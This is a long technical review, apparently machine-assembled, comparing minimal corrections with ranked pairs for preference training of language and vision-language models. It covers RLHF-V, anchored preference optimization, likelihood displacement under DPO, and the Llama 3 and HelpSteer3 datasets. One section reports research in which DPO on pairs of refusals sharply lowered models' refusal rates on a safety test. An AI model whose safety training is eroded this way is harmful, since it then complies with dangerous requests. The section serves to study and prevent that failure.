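If every word is one token, "Two dogs are sleeping on a blue sofa" has seven unchanged tokens and one changed token, so $N$ is 12. "Blue" gets 5/12 of the weight, compared with 1/8 in a plain average. The six words before it have the same weights in both versions and still cancel. The remaining terms compare "blue" with "red" at a weight of 5/12, and the final "sofa" in each version at a weight of 1/12.

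When an annotator deletes words, training also raises the probability of the words that remain, much as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) would. Suppose the model writes "Two dogs are sleeping beside a cat" and the annotator deletes the last three words. $N$ is then 19 for the original and 4 for the correction. Each of the first four words has a weight of 1/4 in the preferred answer but only 1/19 in the dispreferred one, so their contributions no longer cancel.

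### Results on 146 answers

Before using the corrections, the researchers fine-tuned the model on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with answers written by people. Human annotators then checked 146 answers from each version of the model. The table gives the percentage of answers with each kind of false statement.

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
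| None (Muffin) | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Visual questions only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Visual questions, then corrections with ordinary DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Visual questions, then corrections with dense DPO | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The paper's headline figure, a 34.8% reduction in hallucination, is the relative fall in the share of answers that mention objects not in the image, from 33.6% to 21.9%. The share of answers with any false statement fell by 26%, and more than half still had one.

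The number of answers with a false statement fell from 109 to 81. Fine-tuning on visual questions accounts for 14 of the 28 improved answers, the corrections with ordinary DPO for 11, and the extra weight in dense DPO for 3. The corrections therefore mattered more than the weighting, and a difference of three answers is too small to show that the weighting helped. Dense DPO led to fewer position errors than ordinary DPO but more number errors. The corrections also account for the whole reduction in object errors, since fine-tuning on visual questions did not reduce them.

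The improvement was larger on Object HalBench, which checks long photo descriptions for common objects that aren't in the photo. The share of descriptions with such an error fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, slightly below the 13.6% of GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time. But GPT-4V mentioned 2.1 times as many objects.

To get more detailed descriptions, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on 1,200 descriptions written by GPT-4V. The model then mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, but the share of its answers with a false statement rose to 75.3%, about the same as Muffin's starting rate. They conclude that the training text should match what a model can recognize in an image. Correcting the model's own answers is one way to keep the text close to what it can recognize.

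The RLHF-V paper also argues that the corrections taught the model not to assume that objects are present because they suit the scene. For ten objects common in street scenes, LLaVA-1.5, another open vision-language model, had an error rate of 20.6% over all images and 28.0% on images of streets. The rates for RLHF-V were 2.3% and 4.6%. The increase for RLHF-V was smaller in percentage points, but its rate doubled, while that of LLaVA-1.5 rose by about a third. RLHF-V therefore made far fewer of these errors both overall and on street images, but it isn't clear that it relied less on the scene.

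### Were 200 corrections worth 2,200 rankings?

To compare corrections with ranked pairs, Yu and colleagues trained a model on 2,200 rankings from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) instead of their corrections. Crowdworkers had chosen the answer with fewer hallucinations or, if neither had any, the more helpful one. A model trained on 200 corrections had about the same error rate as the model trained on the rankings, so one correction would be as useful as eleven rankings.

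However, the datasets differed in which model wrote the answers as well as in the kind of feedback. The corrected answers came from Muffin, the model being trained, while the ranked answers came from Sun and colleagues' version of LLaVA, whose typical mistakes may have been different. For a fair test, people would need to correct and rank answers from the same model to the same requests.

The source of the data seems to matter. When Yu and colleagues used their data and method on LLaVA, the share of answers with a false statement fell by only 5.9% in relative terms. For Muffin, the corrections reduced it by 15% after the fine-tuning on visual questions.

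In a later comparison, ranked pairs did better than human corrections, reversing the earlier result. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 on ranked pairs of its own answers. Another model split each answer into separate claims, judged whether each was true, and ranked the answer with fewer false claims higher. Sampling both answers from the same model with the same settings kept their style similar, which is another way to reduce spurious regularities. After this training, 10.1% of descriptions on Object HalBench included an object that was not in the image, compared with 28.5% after training on the human corrections of Muffin's answers. Without the controlled sampling, ranked pairs gave a rate of 25.7%, only slightly better than the corrections.

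The efficiency claim is also based on the number of examples rather than their cost. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 rankings, or 30 cents each. At that price, 2,200 rankings would cost $660, so 200 corrections would save money only if each cost less than $3.30.

### Corrections in someone else's words

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) argues that even a correction of the model's own answer may be hard to learn if someone else wrote the correction. If the reference model gives the corrected answer almost no probability, a tiny absolute increase in that probability is a large relative increase. The DPO margin then widens quickly and the updates shrink, while the model is still very unlikely to write the corrected answer.

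Their solution was to begin with SFT, as Berger and colleagues did with post-edits. GPT-4V corrected LLaVA-1.5's answers with as few changes as possible. They fine-tuned the model on these corrections and other good answers, then trained it with a preference loss based on DPO. On AMBER, another test of image descriptions, 34.7% of the original model's descriptions had an error. SFT alone reduced this to 23.2%, preference training alone to 22.6%, and the two together to 11.6%.

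Their loss also gave more weight to sentences with worse errors and to sentences where the model had misread the image. Removing both weightings raised the error rate to only 12.6%, so weighting again made little difference.

The argument about improbable answers applies better to rewritten answers than to minimal edits, because the model could easily have written a small correction like "blue sofa" itself. Yang and colleagues showed that DPO barely raised the probability of corrected answers, but they measured this on 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised significantly.

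Lim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Your Own Voice*, had LLaVA-1.5 rewrite its own answers to fix errors and add missing details. Object detectors and other vision-language models found the errors. DPO on 5,200 pairs of original and rewritten answers reduced the share of descriptions with false objects on Object HalBench from 51.4% to 12.2%. When GPT-4V wrote the corrections, the share fell to 38.4%. But GPT-4V had to find the errors itself, so the advantage of self-correction may come partly from better error detection. The self-corrections also weren't minimal edits, because they added detail.

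### Fewer errors by saying less

Lim and colleagues' model described less than before, despite the added detail in its training data. On AMBER, the share of annotated objects that its descriptions mentioned, called coverage, fell from 50.5% to 40.8%. Yang and colleagues report 46.1% coverage for a version of RLHF-V, the lowest of the methods they compared. LLaVA-1.5 of the same size, without preference training, had 51.9%.

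Making the feedback more local has not solved this. *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (2025) goes further than dense DPO by training only on the false segments and their corrections. The survey *Hallucination in Multimodal Foundation Models* (Guo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes SENTINEL, which builds preference pairs from single sentences and finds the errors with object detectors. In Lim and colleagues' tests, SENTINEL reduced errors on Object HalBench to 12.6%, but coverage on AMBER fell to 43.7%.

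*Beyond Seeing* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for DPO on 8,386 pairs with fine-grained corrections. The error rate on AMBER fell from 35.9% to between 25% and 27%, but coverage fell too. Giving severe errors more weight did not consistently improve the results. The trade-off also appears outside preference training. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) examined methods that intervene while a model is writing, and none both reduced errors and made the descriptions more informative.

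A model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong, and objects named late in a description are more often absent from the image. *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) measures how much of the improvement this explains in four preference-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5, not including RLHF-V. The version trained with RLAIF-V wrote slightly longer descriptions than the original model (93 words against 90) but named fewer kinds of object in each (2.2 against 3.2).

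Lee then made the original model stop writing earlier, so that it covered only as many of the objects in the images as each trained model did. For three of the four trained models, this alone reproduced 58–86% of the reduction in false mentions. The fourth had improved too little for a reliable estimate. At equal coverage, the RLAIF-V version's rate of false mentions was still four to five percentage points lower than the original model's.

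Making the three trained models write more did not restore the missing objects. At least 94% of the additional mentions repeated objects the description had already named. Comparing descriptions of equal length would therefore miss most of the problem, and Lee recommends reporting error rates together with coverage.

Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *Beyond Saying Less* when they trained a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by reinforcement learning. When the whole description gets a single reward, one false object also counts against all the true statements around it. Two standard methods that work this way reduced the number of facts in a detailed description from 42 to 32 with one method and 24 with the other.

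Their own method gives each clause a separate reward. It penalizes clauses with a false object, rewards clauses that correctly name a new object, and slightly penalizes clauses with no objects. Coverage on AMBER rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the share of false mentions hardly changed (4.9% to 4.8%). On other photos with more complete labels, false mentions fell from 11.8% to 9.4% and coverage rose from 50.5% to 69.6%.

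When Long and colleagues rewarded whole descriptions for both accuracy and coverage, without the separate rewards, coverage rose but the share of false mentions reached 17%. Their method also needs more information than corrections provide. They labelled 160 kinds of object as present or absent in each of 5,000 images so they could reward true statements as well as penalise false ones. An annotator who corrects only false statements doesn't add the objects that the model left out.

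## Minimal revisions by a stronger model, and why near-identical pairs can fail

Yu and colleagues compared corrections with rankings, but each kind of feedback concerned a different model's answers, so two things differed at once. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, came closer to a fair test by having one strong model both correct and rank answers. They used GPT-4-turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, as the annotator, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model from Meta.

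### Four datasets from the same requests

All four datasets use the same 32,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of ranked answers. For the first dataset, Llama answered each request and GPT-4-turbo revised the answer, a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). GPT-4-turbo was instructed to improve the answer "minimally", to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy whatever needed no correction. For the second, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo picked the better one by the same criteria. The third used answers by other models that UltraFeedback already ranked. For the fourth, GPT-4-turbo wrote its own answer from scratch, which counted as better than Llama's.

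| Dataset | Edit distance between the two answers (characters) | Tokens in common |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 1,108 | 43% |
| Judged pairs, Llama's answers | 1,258 | 39% |
| Judged pairs, other models' answers | 1,203 | 18% |
| Unrevised GPT-4-turbo answers | 1,607 | 24% |

The paper says that the revisions give the best contrasts "by a wide margin". This is true compared with the unrevised answers, but the revisions were only 12% closer to the originals than Llama's two answers were to each other. The average distance between an original and its revision was also more than a thousand characters, so GPT-4-turbo changed far more than a word or two.

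In one example, a user asked how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" was to a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris. Llama's answer said in one place that two were in Paris and in another that three were. GPT-4-turbo corrected the "two" to "three", but it also reworded most sentences and added a remark about Paris's "iconic status as a culinary capital". The request for more engaging answers encourages additions like this, much as translators' preferences lead to over-editing.

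### Losses with a fixed point of comparison

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that the right way to train a model depends both on which answer is better and on how the preferred answer compares with what the model already writes. If the two answers in a pair deserve 8 and 6 out of 10 but the model usually writes answers worth 9, making the preferred answer more likely would make the model worse. About 80% of the preferred answers in the third dataset came from models weaker than Llama.

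Their anchored preference optimization (APO) therefore comes in two versions. Let $r_w = \beta\, g_\theta(x,y_w)$ and $r_l = \beta\, g_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the scaled log-ratios of the two answers, which are 0 at the start of training. The losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma(r_w) + \sigma(r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma(r_w) - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the probability of the preferred answer above its starting value and lowers the probability of the dispreferred answer below its starting value. It suits pairs whose preferred answer is better than the model's own. APO-down lowers the probability of both answers, the dispreferred one more, and suits pairs whose preferred answer is worse than the model's own.

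At the first step, APO-zero and DPO push in the same direction. They differ later because $\sigma$ flattens away from 0. Once the dispreferred answer's probability has fallen a long way, APO-zero hardly pushes it further down, but it still pushes the preferred answer's probability up if that probability is near its starting value. DPO scales both pushes by a single factor, so they weaken together.

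### Scores for each dataset and loss

MixEval-Hard is a set of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama answered 41.45% correctly on the June 2024 version and 40.5% on the August version. The researchers saved each model at 18 points during training and tested every saved copy. The table gives the largest gain in percentage points, first for June and then for August. KTO-pair is a loss similar to APO-zero, but it compares each answer with the model's overall drift from the reference model instead of with 0.

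| Dataset | SFT | DPO | KTO-pair | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 2.15 / 4.65 | 7.65 / 5.95 | −1.05 / −1.20 |
| Judged, Llama's answers | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 2.45 / 5.05 | 4.65 / 5.35 | 3.65 / 4.25 |
| Judged, other models' answers | −1.95 / 2.85 | 1.10 / 4.30 | −1.00 / 4.05 | 0.80 / 4.65 | 2.70 / 4.80 |
| Unrevised GPT-4-turbo answers | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.20 / 2.25 | −1.70 / −4.85 | −6.50 / 1.65 |

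The best result, a gain of 7.65 points, closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. It came from revisions with APO-zero. (The June scores for SFT need some caution. The paper gives exactly the same best score, average and spread for revisions and for judged pairs, which looks like a copying error.)

GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred answers in both datasets, but with APO-zero, training on its revisions helped while training on its unrevised answers hurt, probably because the unrevised pairs contained more spurious differences. With SFT, the unrevised answers gave better results than the revisions on both versions of the benchmark. SFT never uses the original answer, so it gains nothing from a revision that stays close to that answer.

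The advantage of revisions over judged pairs is less certain. On the August version of the benchmark, the best gains were 5.95 points for revisions and 5.35 for judged pairs, and the researchers used the benchmark itself to choose the best of 18 saved models. The June version has 988 questions, so the sampling error on a single score is about 1.6 points. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, judged pairs gained the most at 7.63 points, compared with 6.99 for unrevised answers and 5.08 for revisions.

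The gain was also uneven. About half of the 7.65 points came from general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. An important difference between the two kinds of feedback also remained, because the revisions contained text by a stronger model, while the judgements only chose between Llama's own answers.

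With ordinary DPO, training on revisions gained 0.55 points in June, compared with 4.00 for judged pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked 100 held-out pairs from each dataset and found that DPO first raised the probabilities of both answers and then lowered them. Lowering the preferred answer's probability is a poor outcome when that answer is better than anything the model would have written.

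### How a preferred answer loses probability

DPO can widen the margin between two answers while making the preferred one less likely. If training changes the preferred answer's probability from 0.6 to 0.06 and the other's from 0.2 to 0.01, the ratio between them doubles and the loss improves. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. If a model minimises the DPO loss, so does any model made from it by scaling down the probabilities of all the answers in the training data by a common factor and giving the freed probability to any other texts.

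So the loss permits likelihood displacement, but something else must cause it. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) showed in controlled settings that pairs with a small edit distance can cause it. This is a concern for edit pairs, whose main attraction is that the two texts differ so little.

The two versions of the Curie sentence, which end "in Physics in 1903" and "in Chemistry in 1903", show how this can happen. Suppose that SFT has already raised the probability of "Physics" to 0.95, and that the model splits all its probability for the year between 1903 and 1911. After "Physics", 1903 gets 0.8 and 1911 gets 0.2. After "Chemistry", each year gets 0.5.

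The first seven words cancel out. At the eighth, DPO pushes the probability of "Physics" up and that of "Chemistry" down, but the log-probability of "Physics" can rise by only 0.05 before the word is certain. The next word, "in", also cancels out if it is equally likely in both versions.

When the model predicts the year, the preferred version pushes the score of "1903" up by 0.2, the amount by which its probability falls short of 1, and the score of "1911" down by 0.2. The dispreferred version pushes "1903" down by 0.5 and "1911" up by 0.5. If the model's internal state is nearly the same in both versions, because only one earlier word differs, these pushes act on the same scores and add up to −0.3 on "1903" and +0.3 on "1911".

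Suppose training continues until "1903" has lost one point of score relative to "1911":

| Preceding text | Probability of "1903" before | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… in Physics in" | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.30 |
| "… in Chemistry in" | 0.50 | 0.27 | −0.62 |

The year became less likely in both sentences, but more so in the wrong one, so the margin grew by 0.32. The correct sentence gained at most 0.05 at "Physics" and lost 0.30 at "1903", so it is now less likely than before. The lost probability went to "in Physics in 1911", which is false. In a longer text, every word after the correction can lose probability this way if it was more likely after the right word than after the wrong one.

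The example assumes identical internal states. If their similarity is $\rho$, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the net push on "1903" in the correct sentence is $0.2 - 0.5\rho$, so the correct year loses probability when $\rho$ is above 0.4.

### At the changed word itself

The corrected word became more likely in that example, but Razin and colleagues showed that it can also become less likely. They used DPO to train models on a single request whose preferred and dispreferred answers were one token each. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic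 and the second benign.

The way a model scores tokens helps explain where "Yes" comes from. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. Each token has its own list, and the model scores the token by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results (the inner product). DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's numbers minus the dispreferred token's.

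Suppose each word's list has two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how plain an answer it is. Let "No" be (2, 1), "Never" (3, 0) and "Yes" (−2, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−1, 1). One step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 1, so "No" gains on "Never" as intended. But the step also raises the score of "Yes" by 3, because both words in the pair are negative and subtracting one from the other removes most of what "No" means.

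Training also changes the tokens' output vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. Razin and colleagues prove that a preferred one-token answer could never lose probability if the hidden state stayed fixed. In practice, whether it loses probability depends on which has the larger effect, the change in the hidden state or the change in the output vectors.

Training on a single pair doesn't always make the preferred answer less likely. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on one pair, the preferred answer became more likely, as intended. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many of the preferred answers became less likely, because updates for one answer also affected others with related meanings. The 2025 paper *Stable Preference Optimization* proves that similar answers can cause such a fall. Its training curves resemble those for DPO on revisions, with the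 probability of the preferred answer rising slowly at first and then declining.

### Hidden similarity and edit distance

Razin and colleagues extended their analysis to longer answers and derived a measure of which pairs cause trouble, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's hidden states over all positions in the preferred answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the dispreferred answer. Then

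$$\text{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

where $\langle H_w, H_l \rangle$ is the inner product of the two sums and $\lVert H_w \rVert^2$ is the inner product of $H_w$ with itself. The first term is large when the answers have similar hidden states, so that pushing one down also pushes the other down. The second measures how much the words of the preferred answer support one another. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The full theory gives each pair of positions its own weight, which depends on the model's predictions there, as in the example of the year. These weights are mostly positive in practice, and the score simply sets them all to 1.

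To test the score, the researchers ranked the UltraFeedback pairs by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group with DPO. The log-probability of the preferred answers rose in the groups with low scores and fell in those with higher scores, and the fall was always larger when the score was higher. When they ranked the same pairs by edit distance instead, the pattern disappeared. The preferred answers became more likely in almost every group, and the few decreases were small.

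This limits what follows from Pal and colleagues' result but doesn't refute it. UltraFeedback pairs are separate answers to the same request, so one-word differences are rare, though they do occur. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pair in which both answers are "Female." and another in which the answers differ only in whether Dan is called "the protagonist" and whether he got "a coke" or "coke". None of Razin and colleagues' datasets consisted of corrections.

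The score also depends on length. More than 99% of the inner products between hidden states in Llama-3-8B were positive, so a longer dispreferred answer tends to raise the score. In the extreme case where all hidden states are the same unit vector, a preferred answer of $m$ tokens and a dispreferred one of $n$ tokens score $m(n-m)$. Replacing one token with another then gives 0, and deleting tokens gives a positive score. This suggests that deleting something, such as a false mention of a cat, may be riskier than replacing it, though nobody has tested this on edit pairs.

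Some researchers favor close pairs. *DCRM* (2025) rates a pair highly if one answer is much better than the other, the edit distance is small, and the reference model finds the two about equally likely. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) creates a new preferred answer by improving the dispreferred one, with the original preferred answer as a guide, then gives the differing tokens extra weight. Closeness makes it clearer what the preference is about, but also makes it harder to lower one answer's probability without lowering the other's.

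### Training a model to refuse, and getting the opposite

Displacement often does no harm, since many different answers to a request can be good. Razin and colleagues studied refusals of dangerous requests, where it could matter. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model, write two answers to each request in SORRY-Bench, a safety test. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to rank the answers when both refused or both complied.

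Both models already refused most requests before training. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over another. The training was meant only to increase refusals, but Llama's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on new requests fell by similar amounts.

Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two compliant answers both had high length-adjusted CHES scores. Training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, training raised the refusal rate, as intended. The problem returned when they kept more than 15%.

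Displacement occurred here with ranked pairs that were not edits, so it is not limited to corrections. By this measure, a correction that turns a compliant answer into a refusal would probably be safe because the two answers have little in common, but an edit that polishes the wording of a refusal would be dangerous.

### Holding the preferred answer up

The simplest remedy is to add the SFT loss on the preferred answer, as Berger and colleagues did for post-edits and Meta did for Llama 3. This loss also trains the opening that both answers share. Adding it prevented the drop in the refusal experiment, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Running SFT before DPO is not enough by itself, because Razin and colleagues found displacement with and without it.

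DPO-Positive, Pal and colleagues' own remedy, acts only when it is needed. It replaces the margin in the DPO loss with

$$g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda \max\big(0, -g_\theta(x,y_w)\big)$$

The last term is 0 as long as the preferred answer is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, each further drop in its log-probability is penalized $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as in DPO. In the Curie example, the correct sentence lost at least 0.24 in log-probability, so with $\lambda = 5$ the penalty would be at least 1.2, more than the 0.32 that the year added to the margin. While the penalty applies, training pushes the preferred answer up $1+\lambda$ times as strongly as it pushes the other down, so the two pushes on their shared opening no longer cancel, and the opening becomes more likely too.

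DPO-Positive protects the probability of the answer as a whole, so one important word can still become less likely if other words make up for it. Fodeh and colleagues tested DPO and variants of it on nearly identical records, in which the wrong version usually had one wrong label or link, or one record too many or too few. On a task that involves labelling clinical messages, DPO made four of six models worse than SFT alone. DPO-Positive scored higher than DPO on all six, but mostly by less than a quarter of a point. IPO, the variant with a finite target, lowered the main score of Llama-3.1-8B from 79 to 13 out of 100.

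Their own method, TAB-PO, adds the SFT loss only for words in the correct record to which the model gives a probability below 0.87. It improved that score for all six models, by 4.5 points on average. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, so that the loss applied only to very unlikely words, reduced a smaller model's average across the task's three scores by 18 points. These results are the best evidence that near-identical pairs can be useful if training keeps the probability of individual correct words from falling, although the researchers built the wrong records themselves, many of them from the models' typical confusions.

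### Weakening the push on the other answer

DPO-Shift multiplies the dispreferred answer's term in the DPO margin by a number $f$ slightly below 1. On UltraFeedback, Yang and colleagues found that lowering the dispreferred answer's probability also lowers the preferred answer's in 71% of pairs, so weakening the dispreferred term should help keep the preferred answer likely. They prove that it does, but also that it shrinks the margin, so the model orders fewer pairs correctly. They therefore recommend keeping $f$ close to 1.

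That may be too cautious for near-identical pairs. In the extreme version of the Curie example, the net push on "1903" becomes $0.2 - 0.5f$. With $f = 0.95$ it is −0.275, hardly better than the −0.3 at $f = 1$, and $f$ would have to be below 0.4 to stop the fall. The shared opening benefits a little, since 5% of the upward push on it no longer cancels.

*ACPO* (2026) uses a similar asymmetry for vision-language models. It keeps the preferred answer's reward fairly steady and mostly lowers the dispreferred answer's. It reports that DPO ended with rewards of about +2 for the preferred answer and −25 for the dispreferred one. The positive reward means that the preferred answer was still more likely than under the reference model. Its likelihood had fallen since early in training, but Razin and colleagues define displacement by comparing the end of training with the beginning, so this doesn't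 count as displacement in their sense.

Other recent work changes the derivation of DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and proves a necessary but not sufficient condition for such a penalty to resist displacement. Its loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to answers that are not in the training data. DPO's reward does not properly account for these answers, so they can absorb the probability that both training answers lose. The paper adds a term to the loss to prevent this.

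Filtering worked best for refusals but is a doubtful choice for corrections. It discarded at least 85% of the pairs, and an annotator's smallest and most precise edits might be among the first removed. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and introducing them in order of difficulty. On UltraFeedback, its method outperformed both DPO-Positive and an added SFT term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps difficult pairs, but uses them only as comparisons that indicate a direction for training, not to widen a margin.

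### Training only on the corrected words

A correction contains the right words, so a model can be trained on those words without also being trained against the original. Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, did this with Qwen3-32B, an open model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained it to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese but answer in English.

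An editor, which could be a program or another language model, found the first place where the reasoning broke the instruction and replaced as little as possible. The model then continued from the corrected text, and the editor made another correction if the new text broke the instruction. In the Chinese example, the editor kept replacing English words with Chinese ones until the model continued in Chinese on its own. Corrections averaged fewer than two tokens. Training applied the SFT loss only to those tokens and penalized drift from the original model elsewhere.

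The model writes a new continuation after each correction, so training doesn't raise the probability of an old ending in one version and lower it in the other. The researchers compared this method with SFT on the same texts in full, SFT on full texts supplied by a GPT model, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that gives each complete text one reward. The table shows the percentage of instructions followed, for familiar and new kinds of instruction, and accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of hard mathematics problems.

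| Training | Familiar instructions | New kinds of instruction | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| SFT on the full corrected texts | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| SFT on full texts from a GPT model | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Corrected words only, fixed dataset | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Corrected words only, new corrections during training | 97 | 34 | 59 |

The rise from 40% to 87% occurred even though both models trained on the same corrected texts. SFT makes larger updates for improbable corrected words than for expected ones, but a long text has so many expected words that their small updates can together outweigh the correction. Information about which words the editor changed therefore helped much more here than the extra weight on corrected words did in RLHF-V.

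Collecting new corrections as the model improved worked best on familiar instructions but much less well on new kinds, perhaps because the training became more specialised. The instructions also covered things like language and format, where violations are easier to find than factual errors. Yakovleva and colleagues described a DPO version of their method but did not test it, so we don't know whether using the rejected words would have helped.

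## Edits and rankings collected at scale for Llama 3 and HelpSteer3

Meta collected both edits and rankings from people for Llama 3, its 2024 family of open models, and Nvidia did the same for HelpSteer3, a public dataset from 2025. Both projects gathered data for general chat models and were much larger than the experiments described so far. Their results show a good deal about how each signal works when many paid annotators produce it, though neither project was designed to compare the two.

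### Llama 3: ranking first, then editing

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, annotators held conversations with the models and compared two answers from different models at every turn. They marked their preferred answer as significantly better, better, slightly better or marginally better. They could then improve that answer by editing it themselves or telling the model what to fix.

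Some requests therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Many of the edits probably went beyond minimal corrections, because annotators were improving an answer they already preferred, and a model that rewrites its own answer may change far more than the annotator asked for.

The team trained the reward model on the three-way rankings, using preference data from all rounds so far. DPO used only the newest batches, because they came from models most like the one being trained. For both, the team kept only pairs in which the chosen answer was rated "better" or "significantly better". The paper doesn't specify whether DPO used the edited answer as the preferred one.

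Edits affected SFT mostly indirectly. For each request, the latest model wrote 10 to 30 answers, the reward model picked the best one, and SFT trained on it. An annotator's edit could change what the reward model scored highly, but SFT usually didn't train on the edited text itself.

When the model used tools such as a search engine, annotators instead compared two messages at each step and edited one only if both had major problems. The conversation then continued from the chosen or edited message. Ranking two broken search queries would have been little use, because neither would work. The team first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to edit.

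For code, the team generated about a million conversations, ran each solution through syntax checks and tests, and had the model revise its own solution if a check failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but right after revision. This works for code because a program can detect many of the errors.

### Two changes to DPO

The Llama 3 team left special formatting tokens out of the DPO loss. These tokens mark who a message is from and where it ends. With them in the loss, the model sometimes repeated the end of its answer or stopped abruptly. The team hypothesizes that DPO pushes the probability of these tokens both up and down, because they occur in both the preferred and the rejected answer.

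The math of the DPO margin supports this for the end marker, which follows different text in each answer. Training makes the model more likely to stop after the preferred answer and less likely to stop after the other one. If the model's internal states at the two endings are similar, these effects conflict, as they did for "1903" in the Curie example, and the model may learn to stop too early or too late.

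The team also added the SFT loss on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, to preserve formatting and prevent likelihood displacement. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not compare scores with and without either change, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

### HelpSteer3: separate jobs for feedback, editing and ranking

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took requests from public collections of chatbot conversations and had a range of models write two answers to each. More than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries worked on the feedback and edits. Three to five people rated how helpful each answer was and explained their rating in 2 to 10 sentences. The researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most.

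A separate group of annotators then edited answers to address this feedback. They skipped answers that most reviewers had rated perfectly helpful, which needed no changes, and those that most had rated not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same requests and answers for its rankings. Three to five annotators per pair chose the better answer, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could also reject both answers but could not call a tie.

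| Dataset | Size |
|---|---|
| Written feedback | 81,642 answers |
| Edits | 14,461 answers |
| Good edits paired with bad ones | 3,274 answers |
| Rankings | 40,476 pairs, by over 6,400 annotators |

### Edits that ignored the feedback

At first, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing. When the researchers examined these disagreements, they found that the feedback was right much more often than the editor. They attribute this to incentives, because an editor who acknowledges a serious flaw then has to fix it, while a reviewer only has to describe it. Deleting text is also easier than writing it, and the bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average.

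In one example, a reviewer objected that an answer listing points about destination weddings included a generic one about "unique experiences." The good edit only deleted that point. The bad edit also removed a point about the local economy and added remarks about vendor prices and legal ceremonies. Translators over-edited in much the same way.

Annotators redid many of the bad edits, and the researchers kept both versions as training data. Each editor also summarized their changes. A language model compared the summary with each piece of feedback, and the researchers removed any feedback that the editor had not addressed. This check doesn't detect changes that nobody requested.

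### The copying shortcut

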